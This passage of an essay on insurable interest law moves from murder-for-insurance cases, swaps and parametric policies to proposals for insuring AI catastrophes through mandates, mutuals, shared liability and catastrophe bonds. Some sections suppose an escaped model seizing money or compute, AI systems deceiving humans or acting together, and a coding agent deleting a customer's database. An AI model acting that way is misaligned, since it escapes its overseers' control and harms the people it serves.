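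The companies argued that void policies could not have given Dennison a reason to kill, since the law presumed that she knew they were worthless. The court answered that she had killed because she thought they were valid. The companies also argued that checking for an insurable interest before a sale was an impossible burden. But they had reserved the right to demand proof of one in all three policies, and the court saw no reason why checking before a sale should be harder than after a death. The court wrote that policies sold to people without an insurable interest "are illegal because they are dangerous". It held that life insurers must take reasonable care not to sell them, and it upheld a jury award of $75,000.

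The insurers' behaviour fits Loshin's theory well, although the small size of the policies might also explain it. The judgment also provides a good counterargument, because the insurers owed the victim's family damages for selling the policies carelessly, and these came to more than eleven times their face value. Loshin doubts that liability for negligence would help much, because an insurer could claim not to have foreseen how a court would rule. That defence would have been weak in *Weldon*, since Alabama's courts had already held that being an aunt was not enough to give an insurable interest, but it would be stronger where the law is unsettled.

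The insurable interest rule also helped the jury find the insurers careless, because it identified a question the insurers should have asked. If Alabama had abolished the rule, the jury would have had to decide directly whether the insurers should have seen that Dennison was dangerous, which is a more relevant question but harder to answer. The rule would not have protected Shirley from her own parents, who could lawfully have insured her.

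### Employers and investors

Many employers have bought life insurance on ordinary employees, partly for tax reasons, though employers rarely have a motive to murder their staff. Critics call this "dead peasant" insurance. American courts have generally required the employee to be crucial to the business, and in *Mayo v. Hartford* (2002) a federal court applying Texas law found that Wal-Mart had no insurable interest in its rank-and-file workers. Delaware's statute, by contrast, lists employers among those who have an interest. Since 2006, federal tax law has generally taxed the employer's gain on such a policy unless the employee agreed to it in writing.

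English law, by contrast, is strict. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Updated draft Insurable Interest bill for review* (2018) explains that a business may, strictly speaking, insure a key employee only for the value of the notice period, even if losing that person would cost it far more. The rule therefore prevents small companies that depend on one or two people from insuring their full loss. Loshin would say that Wal-Mart's policies were also harmless, at least with respect to murder, because a company whose employees kept dying would soon have trouble hiring.

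Policies that investors arrange on the lives of strangers are harder to classify. *Grigsby* let people sell their life policies, and by the early 2000s investors were buying large numbers of unwanted ones from older Americans. From about 2004 financial firms pooled these policies and sold shares in the pools, which raised demand beyond the supply of suitable policies, so promoters persuaded older people to take out new ones. Insurers called this gambling on strangers' lives. *Catalysts for Clarification* (Bloink, 2010) reports the investors' reply that a resale market helped consumers, who could otherwise sell a policy back only to the insurer.

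The Delaware Supreme Court's *PHL Variable Insurance Company v. Price Dawe 2006 Insurance Trust* (2011) concerned a $9 million life insurance policy issued in March 2007. The insurer alleged that Price Dawe never meant to keep the policy, and that an investment company paid $376,111 that May for the trust that held it. Dawe died in 2010, and the insurer began its challenge that November, although the policy's terms barred most challenges after two years.

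The court held that a policy without an insurable interest is void from the start, so its two-year limit on challenges never takes effect. But it held that people may insure their own lives even if they intend to sell the policy immediately. An investor may not use someone as a front to get a policy the investor could not buy directly, and courts should look at who pays the premiums to decide who really obtained it.

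Lower courts found this line hard to apply. According to Orrick's *Delaware Federal Court Issues Important Post-Price Dawe Opinion* (2012), a federal judge who had voided one policy reversed that order after *Price Dawe*, because neither an intention to sell nor borrowing to pay the premiums is enough to void a policy. Insurers can therefore collect premiums for years before anyone knows whether a policy is valid, an uncertainty Loshin complains about. Delaware's insurance code reduces the insurer's advantage by letting the insured's estate recover a payout from a holder with no insurable interest. The Delaware Supreme Court later confirmed that the estate can recover even when the policy was void from the start.

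The Delaware court relied on the state's constitutional ban on gambling to distinguish policies that investors arrange from genuine policies that they buy later, so the older objection that these policies are gambling still has some force. Moral hazard does not explain the distinction, because an investor who buys a genuine policy the day after it is issued has the same reason to want an early death as one who arranged the policy. Consent does not explain it either, since the insured person cooperates in both cases.

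### Credit default swaps

Contracts that pay out on other people's losses are now common, but most of them are not legally insurance. The best known is the credit default swap, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays if a named borrower defaults. An investor who owns $10 million of a company's bonds might pay 1%, or $100,000, a year for a swap on that amount. If the company defaults and its bonds fall to 40% of their face value, the investor loses $6 million on the bonds and the seller pays $6 million. Someone who owns none of the bonds can buy the same swap, known as an uncovered or naked swap, and collect the same $6 million.

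In 1997 the swaps industry asked Robin Potts, an English barrister, whether credit default swaps were insurance, which British banks may not sell. Potts concluded that they were not, partly because the seller must pay whether or not the buyer has suffered a loss or has any insurable interest. The lack of an insurable interest, which would void an insurance policy, therefore helps keep a swap outside insurance law. The industry still relied on this opinion in 2016, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Insurable Interest and Parametric Policies*. The law firm Linklaters told the Commissions that a swap should not become insurance merely because its buyer owns the debt.

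A swap also had to avoid being treated as an unenforceable bet. Britain exempted investment contracts from its gaming laws in 1986. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 overrode state gambling laws for most swaps between large investors. It overrode state laws against "bucket shops", businesses that took bets on share prices without trading any shares. The Act also kept most of these swaps largely outside federal regulation.

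New York then tried to bring some of them back under insurance law. In September 2008, days after the Federal Reserve rescued AIG, an insurer that had sold swaps on a huge scale, the state announced that it would regulate covered swaps as insurance from January 2009. It left uncovered swaps alone because an insurance regulator had no clear authority over contracts whose buyers had nothing to insure. The stricter rules would therefore have applied to swaps whose buyers had a real stake. New York suspended the plan in November 2008 as federal agencies prepared their own rules, and in 2010 Congress barred states from regulating swaps as insurance.

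The European Union did the reverse. Since November 2012 it has banned uncovered swaps on government debt, after several politicians blamed speculators for worsening the Greek debt crisis. A company that owns none of the government's bonds can still buy a swap to protect other assets whose value moves with those bonds, such as shares in a Greek bank. This rule is closer to Lawrence's factual test from 1806 than to Eldon's demand for a legal right.

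Critics of uncovered swaps worry that holders will try to cause the default. Holders might spread doubts about the borrower, or buy so many swaps that the price rises and lenders, taking this as a warning, demand higher interest. Critics also argue that such swaps can add to total risk. A bondholder who buys a swap transfers an existing risk to someone else, but two parties with no stake in the debt who bet on a default each take on a new one.

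Defenders reply that most holders are far too small to cause a default, and that their trading makes it easier for bondholders to find someone to sell them a swap. Swap prices also show what investors think of a borrower, sometimes before bond prices do. The International Monetary Fund concluded in 2013 that the evidence did not support the European ban on buying swaps on government debt without a related exposure to insure. That finding was about government debt, however, and a single investor has much more power over a mid-sized company than over a government.

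A dispute over the American homebuilder Hovnanian shows how a holder can use that power. GSO, an investment firm owned by Blackstone, had bought swaps that would pay if Hovnanian missed a debt payment. In 2017 GSO offered Hovnanian cheap financing, and in return the company agreed to miss an interest payment of about $1 million on bonds held by its own subsidiary. Hovnanian could easily afford the payment. A fund that had sold swaps on the company sued, and a federal regulator warned that arrangements like this might be market manipulation. The parties settled in 2018, and Hovnanian paid the interest.

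Requiring buyers to own some debt would not fully solve the problem either. If the bondholder in the earlier example buys swaps on $20 million of debt, it loses $6 million on its bonds in a default but collects $12 million on the swaps. The bonds that satisfy the requirement also let it vote against a plan to rescue the company, which someone who owns no debt cannot do. The legal scholars Henry Hu and Bernard Black call such investors "empty creditors".

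In *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed reviving the insurable interest requirement and applying it to products rather than individual buyers. A government agency would approve a new financial product only if people seemed likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling. This would spare courts from examining each buyer's position and address the concern about strangers adding risk. But the agency would have to predict how people would use a product before anyone had bought it, and a ban would hurt the minority who wanted protection. The test would also do little to prevent manipulation, since most buyers of a swap could be hedging while one pays a company to default.

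### Parametric contracts and industry loss warranties

Some insurance policies also pay without measuring the holder's loss. A parametric policy pays when a measurable event occurs, such as a hurricane above a certain wind speed. An industry loss warranty, which insurers often buy as a kind of reinsurance, pays when a disaster's total cost to the insurance industry passes a set figure. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission give the example of an insurer that collects if a hurricane of at least Category 4 strikes Florida, the industry's losses exceed $10 billion, and the insurer receives some claims.

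The main advantage of parametric cover is that it pays quickly. A group of Caribbean governments buys parametric cover that uses American hurricane and earthquake data to estimate the damage. It pays without an on-site assessment of each government's losses, because such assessments can take months or years.

Because the payout depends on a formula, it may be far more or far less than the holder's loss. The indemnity principle forbids paying more than the loss. The Commissions asked whether a government might have to prove only $1 of loss to collect $15 billion. The law firm BLM told them that, in theory, contracts that pay regardless of loss are "very close to gambling".

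The Commissions' provisional answer was to compare these contracts with valued policies, in which the insurer and the owner of an item such as a painting agree on its value in advance. Courts treat valued policies as indemnity insurance even if the agreed figure turns out to be too high, provided it isn't a sham. A parametric policy could also qualify if its payout was a genuine estimate of the likely loss and the holder had to suffer some loss to collect. The Jamaican government would have no difficulty showing a loss under a policy that paid $1 billion if a powerful hurricane hit Jamaica. Clyde & Co's *Parametric Insurance Paper* finds nothing in the traditional English definition of insurance that rules out a parametric trigger, but it identifies legal uncertainty in places that require an insurable interest when the policy begins or when the loss occurs.

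The same deal can also be written as a derivative, a financial contract, such as a credit default swap, whose payout depends on an outside event or price. The Commissions had heard that parties sometimes choose between insurance and a derivative very late. They compared several contracts covering weather risks. One of the insurance policies capped its payout at a reasonable estimate of the holder's loss and let the insurer demand sworn proof. The derivative's main text didn't mention loss, although a blank loss certificate was attached. The Commissions rejected classifying a contract by how its buyer uses it, because the same document would then be insurance for one buyer and a derivative for another.

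The general clause on non-life insurance in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Short Consultation on Draft Bill* (2016) would have covered parametric contracts, and the Commissions never planned a special clause for them. The general clause required an interest, or a reasonable prospect of one, when the policy began, and an actual interest when the insured event happened. A likely economic loss would have been enough. The Commissions removed the clause in 2018 because hardly anyone had asked for it and Parliament had little time. Parametric insurance in England therefore still depends on the common law and on insurers continuing to require at least some loss.

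A payout that doesn't depend on the insurer's exact loss can reduce moral hazard. Suppose a hurricane leaves an insurer with $60 million in claims. If ordinary reinsurance covers 90% of them, the insurer keeps only ten cents of every dollar it saves by rejecting false claims. If an industry loss warranty pays it a fixed $50 million instead, it keeps the whole dollar. But this works only if the insurer cannot influence the trigger. If the warranty pays once industry losses reach $10 billion, this insurer's claims make up only 0.6% of the total needed. An insurer with 40% of the market could push the total past the threshold by settling its claims generously.

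### Who can influence the loss

The temptation to cause a loss depends on three amounts: the payout (P), the holder's own loss if the event happens (L), and the cost to the holder of making it happen, including the risk of punishment (C). Causing the event is profitable only if P is greater than L + C. The insurable interest requirement ensures that L is more than zero, and the indemnity principle keeps P from exceeding L, but neither rule depends on C.

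For Earle Dennison, P was $6,500, L was close to zero, and she evidently thought C was small. A speculator in hurricane contracts may also have no L, but cannot cause a hurricane. GSO had a low C because Hovnanian wanted a loan. Loshin points out that the law already tolerates some dangerous combinations. If a will leaves a house to one person for life and then to another, the second person gains from the first one's death, but courts don't void the gift.

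An insurable interest can even make C smaller, since relatives, owners and major creditors are often the people best placed to cause the loss. The law firm CMS made a similar point about the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's 2018 draft, which let children insure elderly parents only if they could show a likely economic loss. CMS doubted that a child with money at stake was any safer than one without, and suggested that such a child might be more dangerous.

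Likewise, a fully insured holder's carelessness matters a great deal if only the holder controls the event, and not at all if the holder has no control over it.

A contract is therefore dangerous when its holder can make the loss more or less likely and would be no worse off if it happened. An insurable interest is only a rough guide to this danger. Courts use it partly because they can usually check it from documents when the contract begins. The holder's influence over the event is harder to measure and may change later. For example, GSO had little say over whether Hovnanian paid its interest until Hovnanian needed new financing.

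## What cover against AI catastrophes has been proposed?

Most proposals for insuring AI catastrophes involve liability cover, which pays only what the policyholder legally owes to others. If an AI model shuts down a chain of hospitals and no court would make its developer pay, the developer's insurer owes nothing. The value of such a policy therefore depends on when the law makes developers pay for the harm their models cause.

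The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, on AI policy, suggested that encouraging insurance could lead AI companies to give more weight to public safety. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI replied in comments on the draft that insurance would probably not work without liability (Weil and Arnold 2025). A company that doesn't expect courts to hold it responsible has no reason to buy liability cover. Making the purchase compulsory would not solve this, because premiums would no longer track the harm the company might do.

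Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders, or an average of $1 million a year. If courts would make it pay in only one in five such cases, the fair premium for full cover is $200,000. A safeguard that costs $300,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. But it would cut the premium by only $100,000, so the developer saves money by leaving it out.

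Weil and Arnold list several ways developers could escape liability. Existing law may have gaps, and enforcement may be weak. Legislators could also create safe harbours, which shield a company that meets set standards, or pass federal laws that override state ones.

### What a developer might owe

An American victim can try to prove negligence, meaning that the developer did not take reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law could still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University argued that courts don't always need to understand how a model works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the incident alone. That inference is easy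 because the rule for red lights is well known, but there is no equally obvious rule for how much testing a model needs before release.

The federal government's position on developer liability has shifted during 2026. In March, the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully (Tran 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). By October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks favored existing liability law over new safety rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). That month, the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

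These positions are compatible, since a developer could owe damages when its own model breaks into a company but not when a criminal uses the model to do so. If states followed the March recommendation, a developer's liability policy might pay nothing after an attack by a criminal or terrorist who used its model. Eastland also reports that courts have few precedents for dividing blame between a model's developer and the business that deploys it.

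The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, has drafted a law on liability for the largest AI disasters. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes no matter how careful the developer was. The rule would apply if an event, or a series of events within 12 months, killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did $1 billion of property damage. A disaster that killed 90 people and destroyed $900 million of property might stay under ordinary law.

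The draft covers only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). It exempts the businesses and people who use the models, and voids contracts that make these users reimburse the developer. If several developers worked on a model, a victim could claim the whole sum from any one of them, and the developers would divide the cost afterwards. A developer that published its model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions.

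Under a law like this, insurers would know who needs cover and wouldn't have to argue over whether the developer was careful. They should also expect more claims, because careful developers would owe damages too. Trout argues that placing liability on a single party, as nuclear law does, can lower premiums because insurers don't have to spread their limited capital over several policies for the same accident.

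The Institute's summary of the bill lists no duty to buy insurance. A developer that caused $50 billion of harm would owe $50 billion under the bill, but could pay only what it had. The private designs below are meant to provide more money to pay such a debt. Leung and colleagues suggest judging these designs by which obstacle to insurance each removes.

### Compulsory liability cover

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, proposes a different kind of private oversight. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. He expects them to shop around for the most favourable verifier, as companies selling securities shopped around for the best credit rating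 before the 2008 financial crisis.

Weil would have the law require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability cover. Developers would choose and pay their insurers, but an insurer that approved a reckless developer would have to pay for the resulting harm. The government would set the minimum and check that insurers could pay their claims, leaving insurers to judge which models were safe.

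Each policy would last a year and cover all the developer's activities rather than a particular model. The insurer would set the premium from facts it could observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety evaluations and how widely the developer had deployed its models. It would charge more where it couldn't assess the risk. The insurer would have to reassess the developer during the year in response to a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights or the discovery of unexpected capabilities.

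Weil gives no figure for the minimum. He aims it at what he calls the insurable layer, the losses that private capital can pay for. He concedes that the premium carries no information about losses above that layer. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a $100 billion disaster loses no more in a $1 trillion one, so it has no reason to charge for the difference. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

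For the largest disasters, he supports shared liability among developers, government backstops, and punitive damages when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that limiting or barring punitive damages would make liability easier to insure.

The hardest objection to Weil's plan comes from his own earlier work. In their 2025 comments, Weil and Arnold rejected a tax on AI risk because nobody could measure the risk in advance, but an insurer has to set its premium in advance too. Weil now answers that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell cover, and that insurers covered satellite launches before they had past losses to base prices on. Unlike a tax office, an insurer also loses its own money if the price is too low. This is a good answer for losses the insurer could survive, but Weil's own point about bankrupt insurers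 applies to anything larger.

Weil advises lawmakers on AI and is a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. Neither role gives him an obvious financial interest in the sale of insurance. But he has argued since 2024 that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance, and compulsory cover would make liability effective against firms that otherwise couldn't pay damages.

### Trout's two mandates

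Trout also wants compulsory cover, but he thinks a badly designed mandate would achieve almost nothing. He rejects a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate that would make many developers, and many businesses that deploy their models, insure against harms of all kinds, most of them small. The required limit would be about $100 million, and policyholders could use any insurer.

Trout expects several insurers that specialise in unusual risks to compete for this business. They would keep prices down to win customers and gather data on claims, and would learn about the risk mainly by waiting for losses to happen. He is almost certain that they would exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

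His own proposal is "narrow, deep and restrictive". Only the few frontier developers would have to buy cover, and only against named catastrophic risks, with a limit of $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The insurer would also need strong finances, shown for example by an A rating from AM Best, which grades insurers' ability to pay.

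Insurers would not currently sell the cover that Trout's mandate requires. From conversations with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might offer limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of about 6–10% of the limit, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. Typical cyber policies cost 0.05–0.5% of the limit. If 10% were a fair premium, the insurer would expect to pay out the full $300 million once a decade, so much of the price probably reflects uncertainty about the risk. Trout expects hardly any insurer to go much beyond $500 million, a quarter of what his mandate requires.

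Trout suggests two ways to fill the gap. Lawmakers could encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they don't. Such an association makes ordinary insurers cover a risk together. He prefers the mutual because it would return its surplus to its members and probably spend more on preventing accidents, while the association would charge much higher premiums.

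Either way, a single insurer would probably end up with the whole market. Trout welcomes this, but Weil's plan relies on competition to keep prices accurate, because an insurer that charges too much loses clients and one that charges too little loses money on claims. Trout thinks competing insurers might charge too little for years to win market share, and would hesitate to pay for safety research that also helped their rivals. Competition corrects prices faster when losses are frequent, but an insurer covering catastrophes could undercharge for a decade before a claim showed the mistake, so Trout has the better argument for the risks he wants to cover. A monopoly could overcharge without losing clients to a rival, although a mutual would return any surplus to its members.

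### Why captives are barred

Both of Trout's mandates depend on what he calls pure captives, insurers whose only customer is the company that owns them. Many large corporations have one. A captive costs less than outside cover, lets its owner share less information and gives the owner direct access to reinsurance.

If a developer buys a $2 billion policy from its own captive and later causes a $2 billion disaster, the loss stays within the same corporate group unless the captive has bought reinsurance. The captive may still help victims, because the money set aside in it could be there when they claim. But Trout's main aim is to have an outsider check the developer's decisions, and a captive is unlikely to refuse cover to its owner. A captive would do little about overconfident founders, the race for market share or the neglect of safety research that benefits the whole industry.

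Trout expects the largest developers to use captives wherever the law permits. Under his narrow mandate, smaller developers would then be looking for cover that nobody else was selling.

### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

Trout has since developed the idea of a mutual with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped to handle AI risks, and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers rather than in an expert investigation. A mutual, with its members' money at stake, would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research.

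Frontier developers would jointly own a nonprofit insurer and pay premiums into it, and it would pay when a member owed damages for a catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls this a group captive. It differs from the captives covered by Trout's ban because several rivals would own it. If one member asked for cheap cover for a risky plan, the others would have a reason to refuse because they would share the cost. The model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual for nuclear power operators. Developers could also lend the mutual their engineers, who know far more about the technology than insurers do.

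The mutual's weak point is capital. Suppose five developers each buy $2 billion of cover for an annual premium of 6% of the limit. The mutual would collect $600 million in its first year, and one full loss that year would leave it $1.4 billion short. It would need reinsurance or the right to bill its members after a disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends working with traditional insurers and reinsurers but says they are unlikely to supply most of the money. Most of it would have to come from the developers, so a mutual would mainly redistribute losses within the AI industry.

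Trout doubts that a specialised insurer of this kind would form without government intervention. Developers have few immediate reasons to open their work to competitors and share the cost of competitors' mistakes.

All three authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from their proposal. The company's AIUC-1 framework is a set of auditable safety and security standards for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). A mutual that enforced standards or a government that made cover compulsory would need this sort of work. Kvist was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire, and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

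Trout's financial interest is weaker for his original article. According to his disclosure in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026), he finished that research before joining the company, which did not pay for it. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* had a wider range of contributors, including employees of insurers, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of them work for firms that might sell or buy such cover, though according to the report, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of its claims.

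### Making rivals pay the excess

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a law making every frontier developer liable for part of the damage that another developer could not afford to pay for. The scheme would have no policy or premium. It is modeled on the state guaranty funds, which use money from surviving insurers to pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

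Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $30 billion, but the developer has only $10 billion. The other frontier developers would owe the remaining $20 billion between them. If a formula gave four rivals shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would pay $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion. Friedman sets no upper limit, so in principle the victims could draw on the assets of the whole industry.

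Each developer's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on inputs such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman wants safer firms to owe smaller shares, but these inputs mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its spending on safety and changed nothing else would owe just as much, so the formula would mainly reward doing less AI development. Adding audit results would help, though it would bring back the problem of who does the auditing.

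Under the main trigger Friedman considers, exhaustion, rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. He worries that this might sometimes do harm, since the failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, and less scrupulous competitors might hire its staff and buy its technology. Rivals could instead start paying once the developer has paid a fixed sum or a percentage of what it could pay, or when a public authority decides they should. The earlier rivals start paying, the more of its own loss the responsible developer can pass on. Friedman suggests treating these early payments as loans.

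Friedman accepts that his design depends on ordinary liability law, since rivals owe nothing unless a court first holds one developer responsible. The design also assumes that the rivals can still pay, but a catastrophe severe enough to bankrupt one AI company could cut the value of all the others just when payment was due.

His plan could be combined with a mutual, which developers might set up to cover their new liability to one another's victims. He was a summer fellow at the Institute for Law & AI and has no apparent commercial interest in the plan. Weil supports it as a way to cover losses too large for insurance, and Trout cites Friedman's work on mutuals, so these proposals are not entirely independent of one another.

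### Catastrophe bonds

The designs so far would raise money mainly from insurers and AI companies. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) instead proposes raising it from hedge funds and other large investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

A developer would set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to sell the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets. For a $100 million bond, the developer might pay investors $10–14 million a year. Investors would get their $100 million back if the bond ended without a defined AI catastrophe. If one happened, some or all of the money would go towards covering its costs.

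The 10–14% that investors would earn each year starts from a rough guess that they would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Reti and Weil add four to six times that amount as a reward for taking an unfamiliar risk. If five leading developers each spent $10 million a year, they would support bonds worth about $350–500 million. The AI Frontiers version of the essay suggests that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which is still small compared with the $125 billion Friedman cites as the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

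Developers with worse safety scores on an independent Catastrophic Risk Index would also pay more. No such index exists yet, although Reti and Weil suggest that METR or similar organisations could provide one. Buying a bond would be voluntary at first, but regulators could make a minimum amount a condition of a licence.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cautions that catastrophe bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full sum in advance, whereas ordinary insurers rely on pooling. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Someone would still have to assess the developer before investors could price the bond, so a bond would not replace underwriting or audits.

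### What should set off the payment

A bond's trigger determines when investors lose their money, and Reti and Weil describe three kinds. An escaped model that commits a series of cybercrimes illustrates how they differ.

With a court trigger, the bond would pay after a court awarded damages against the developer. The payment would match a real legal debt, but victims might wait years for it. With a parametric trigger, the bond could pay as soon as monitors found that the model controlled more than a set amount of money or computing power, such as $10 million. This would be much faster, but the model might do great harm below that threshold or cross it without harming anyone. With an index trigger, the bond would pay once AI-related losses across the industry reached a set total, such as $5 billion. Nobody would need to prove which developer was at fault, but a careless developer could then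 pass some of the cost of its failures on to the others.

Reti and Weil suspect that the best arrangement at first would be for a technical event to move the money into escrow and for a court to decide later whether to release it. This would also deal with the old objection to contracts that pay without a loss, since the developer would collect only if it owed something. But victims would still have to wait for the court to rule.

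Several readers of AI Frontiers were unconvinced. One called the trigger conditions "a little hand wavy" and asked what it means for an AI to control resources if the account is in the name of a person who works for the AI. The reader also asked about an AI that tricks a human into helping, models from different developers that act together, and an AI that helps someone obtain a biological weapon. An index would raise the same questions, because somebody has to decide which losses AI caused.

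These questions cause the most trouble for parametric and index triggers, because the contract has to settle them before anything has happened. A court can look at the evidence afterwards, but its answer depends on unsettled liability law. With a parametric trigger, the developer that bought the protection would also hold most of the records showing whether its model had crossed the threshold, so it might exaggerate an incident to collect or hide one to protect its reputation. Independent monitoring would help prevent both.

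None of the designs here would work after the very worst catastrophes, though courts and markets would survive a disaster costing $1 billion. Another reader thought that the catastrophes people worry about most would leave "no courts, no measurement, no industry". Weil acknowledges this limit in his own proposal for compulsory cover, which he restricts to losses that private capital can pay.

### The terms compared

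The designs differ most in whose money pays for a disaster and how much of it there is.

| Design | Who buys | Whose money pays | What triggers payment | Limit | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance mandate (Weil) | Frontier developers | Competing insurers | The developer's legal liability | A legal minimum, with no figure given | Yes |
| Broad mandate, which Trout rejects | Many developers and deployers | Any insurer, including captives | Legal liability, with many exclusions | About $100 million | Yes |
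| Narrow mandate, which Trout prefers | A few frontier developers | A mutual or a joint underwriting association | Legal liability for named catastrophes | $2 billion or more | Yes |
| Mutual (Trout, Kvist and Dattani) | Frontier developers, which also own it | Members, with some help from reinsurers | A member's liability for a catastrophe | At least $2 billion if used to meet Trout's mandate | Could be used to meet a mandate |
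| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | Nobody, because the duty comes from a law | Rival frontier developers | Damages that the liable developer cannot pay, or another set threshold | None stated | Yes |
| Catastrophe bonds (Reti and Weil) | Frontier developers | Investors | A court award, a measured event, an industry loss total or a combination | $350–500 million across five developers at first | Not at first, but regulators could require them |

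## Who could lawfully hold cover against an AI catastrophe?

No court appears to have decided who has an insurable interest in an AI catastrophe, so the likely answers have to be inferred from general insurance law. Much depends on whether a court would follow Lord Eldon's legal-right test from *Lucena* or Mr Justice Lawrence's factual-expectation test, which requires only that the policyholder would almost certainly suffer a loss if the insured event happened.

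Some American statutes on property insurance come closer to Lawrence's view. Section 3401 of New York's Insurance Law defines insurable interest to include any lawful and substantial economic stake in a property's safety. The Maine Legislature's *Insurable interest, property* uses similar words but also requires the interest to exist at the time of the loss.

Neither statute requires the policyholder to own the property. Property Insurance Coverage Law's *One Can Have an Insurable Interest in Property* discusses a New York case about a part-owner of a company that held title to the property, and concludes that an insurable interest doesn't depend on a legal interest. But in another New York case, the court held on appeal that a policyholder's wife had no insurable interest in the damaged dwelling, according to Barclay Damon's *Insurer Resists Property Claim Based On Fraud And Lack Of Insurable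 Interest* (2012).

Neither test depends on whether the holder could cause the loss, and people who might want cover against an AI catastrophe differ greatly in their ability to cause one.

### Developers and their own liability

A developer's main stake in a catastrophe is the damages it might owe. Section 3401 governs only insurance on property, so it doesn't settle whether this potential liability is an insurable interest. English law has clearer authority. Potential liability is enough under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, and in *Feasey* the majority also accepted Steamship Mutual's liability for deaths and injuries as an insurable interest. Motor insurance works on the same basis, since a driver's only stake in a stranger's car is her potential liability for damaging it.

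A developer can meet Lawrence's test even though a catastrophe is very unlikely, because the test concerns what would happen to the holder if the insured event occurred. A house fire is unlikely too, yet homeowners can insure against it. Under a liability policy, the insured event is the developer's own legal debt, so the developer loses by definition. The insurable interest is presumably as large as the debt, so a developer with $10 billion that owes victims $30 billion could insure the full $30 billion, even though it can lose only the $10 billion it has.

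A parametric trigger makes the insurable interest less certain. Suppose a bond pays $100 million once an escaped model controls $10 million of money or computing power, and engineers shut the model down before it harms anyone. The developer may owe nothing, so it would have to point to other losses, such as the cost of the investigation or the loss of customers. Lawrence might have accepted these if they were nearly certain, but Eldon would have looked for a right that the event had damaged. Reti and Weil's escrow arrangement would avoid this problem.

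*Feasey* would also help a developers' mutual that bought parametric cover against its members' liabilities, since Steamship was a mutual with a fixed-sum policy. The developers' case would be weaker in one respect, because Steamship's fixed sums roughly matched its liabilities over many claims, while a mutual with five members might face one claim in decades.

The developer has more power over the loss than any other holder of cover, because it trains the model, decides when to release it and keeps most of the records. A liability policy doesn't let it profit from a disaster, because the money only pays its liabilities to others, but the policy can still make it less careful.

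### Customers, victims and governments

A business that uses an AI model can insure only its own data, equipment and income, and what it might owe its customers. PocketOS, for example, owned the database that the coding agent deleted, so it would have met either test. A hospital group could insure against an AI system shutting down its own wards, but not a competitor's.

Business customers have some control over the size of the loss, since they decide which systems an AI agent can reach and whether it can delete backups. A fully insured customer would have less reason to keep a backup that the agent couldn't access.

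People who have never used the model have the simplest case for holding first-party cover. If an AI-assisted attack burns out a factory's machinery, the owner has lost her own property. Her lost sales during a blackout are harder to classify, because somebody else owns the power lines. A supply contract might satisfy Eldon's test. Without one, she would have to rely on a factual test like Lawrence's or the broad wording of section 3401. She can reduce her loss by buying a generator, but she has almost no power to cause a blackout and would lose a great deal in one. That makes someone like her the least dangerous holder of cover against an AI catastrophe.

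A government buying parametric cover would own some of the damaged buildings, but most of its losses would be emergency spending and lost tax revenue, which are factual losses rather than damage to its property. Under the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's provisional approach to parametric policies, such losses would probably be enough to give it an insurable interest, provided the payout was a genuine estimate of them.

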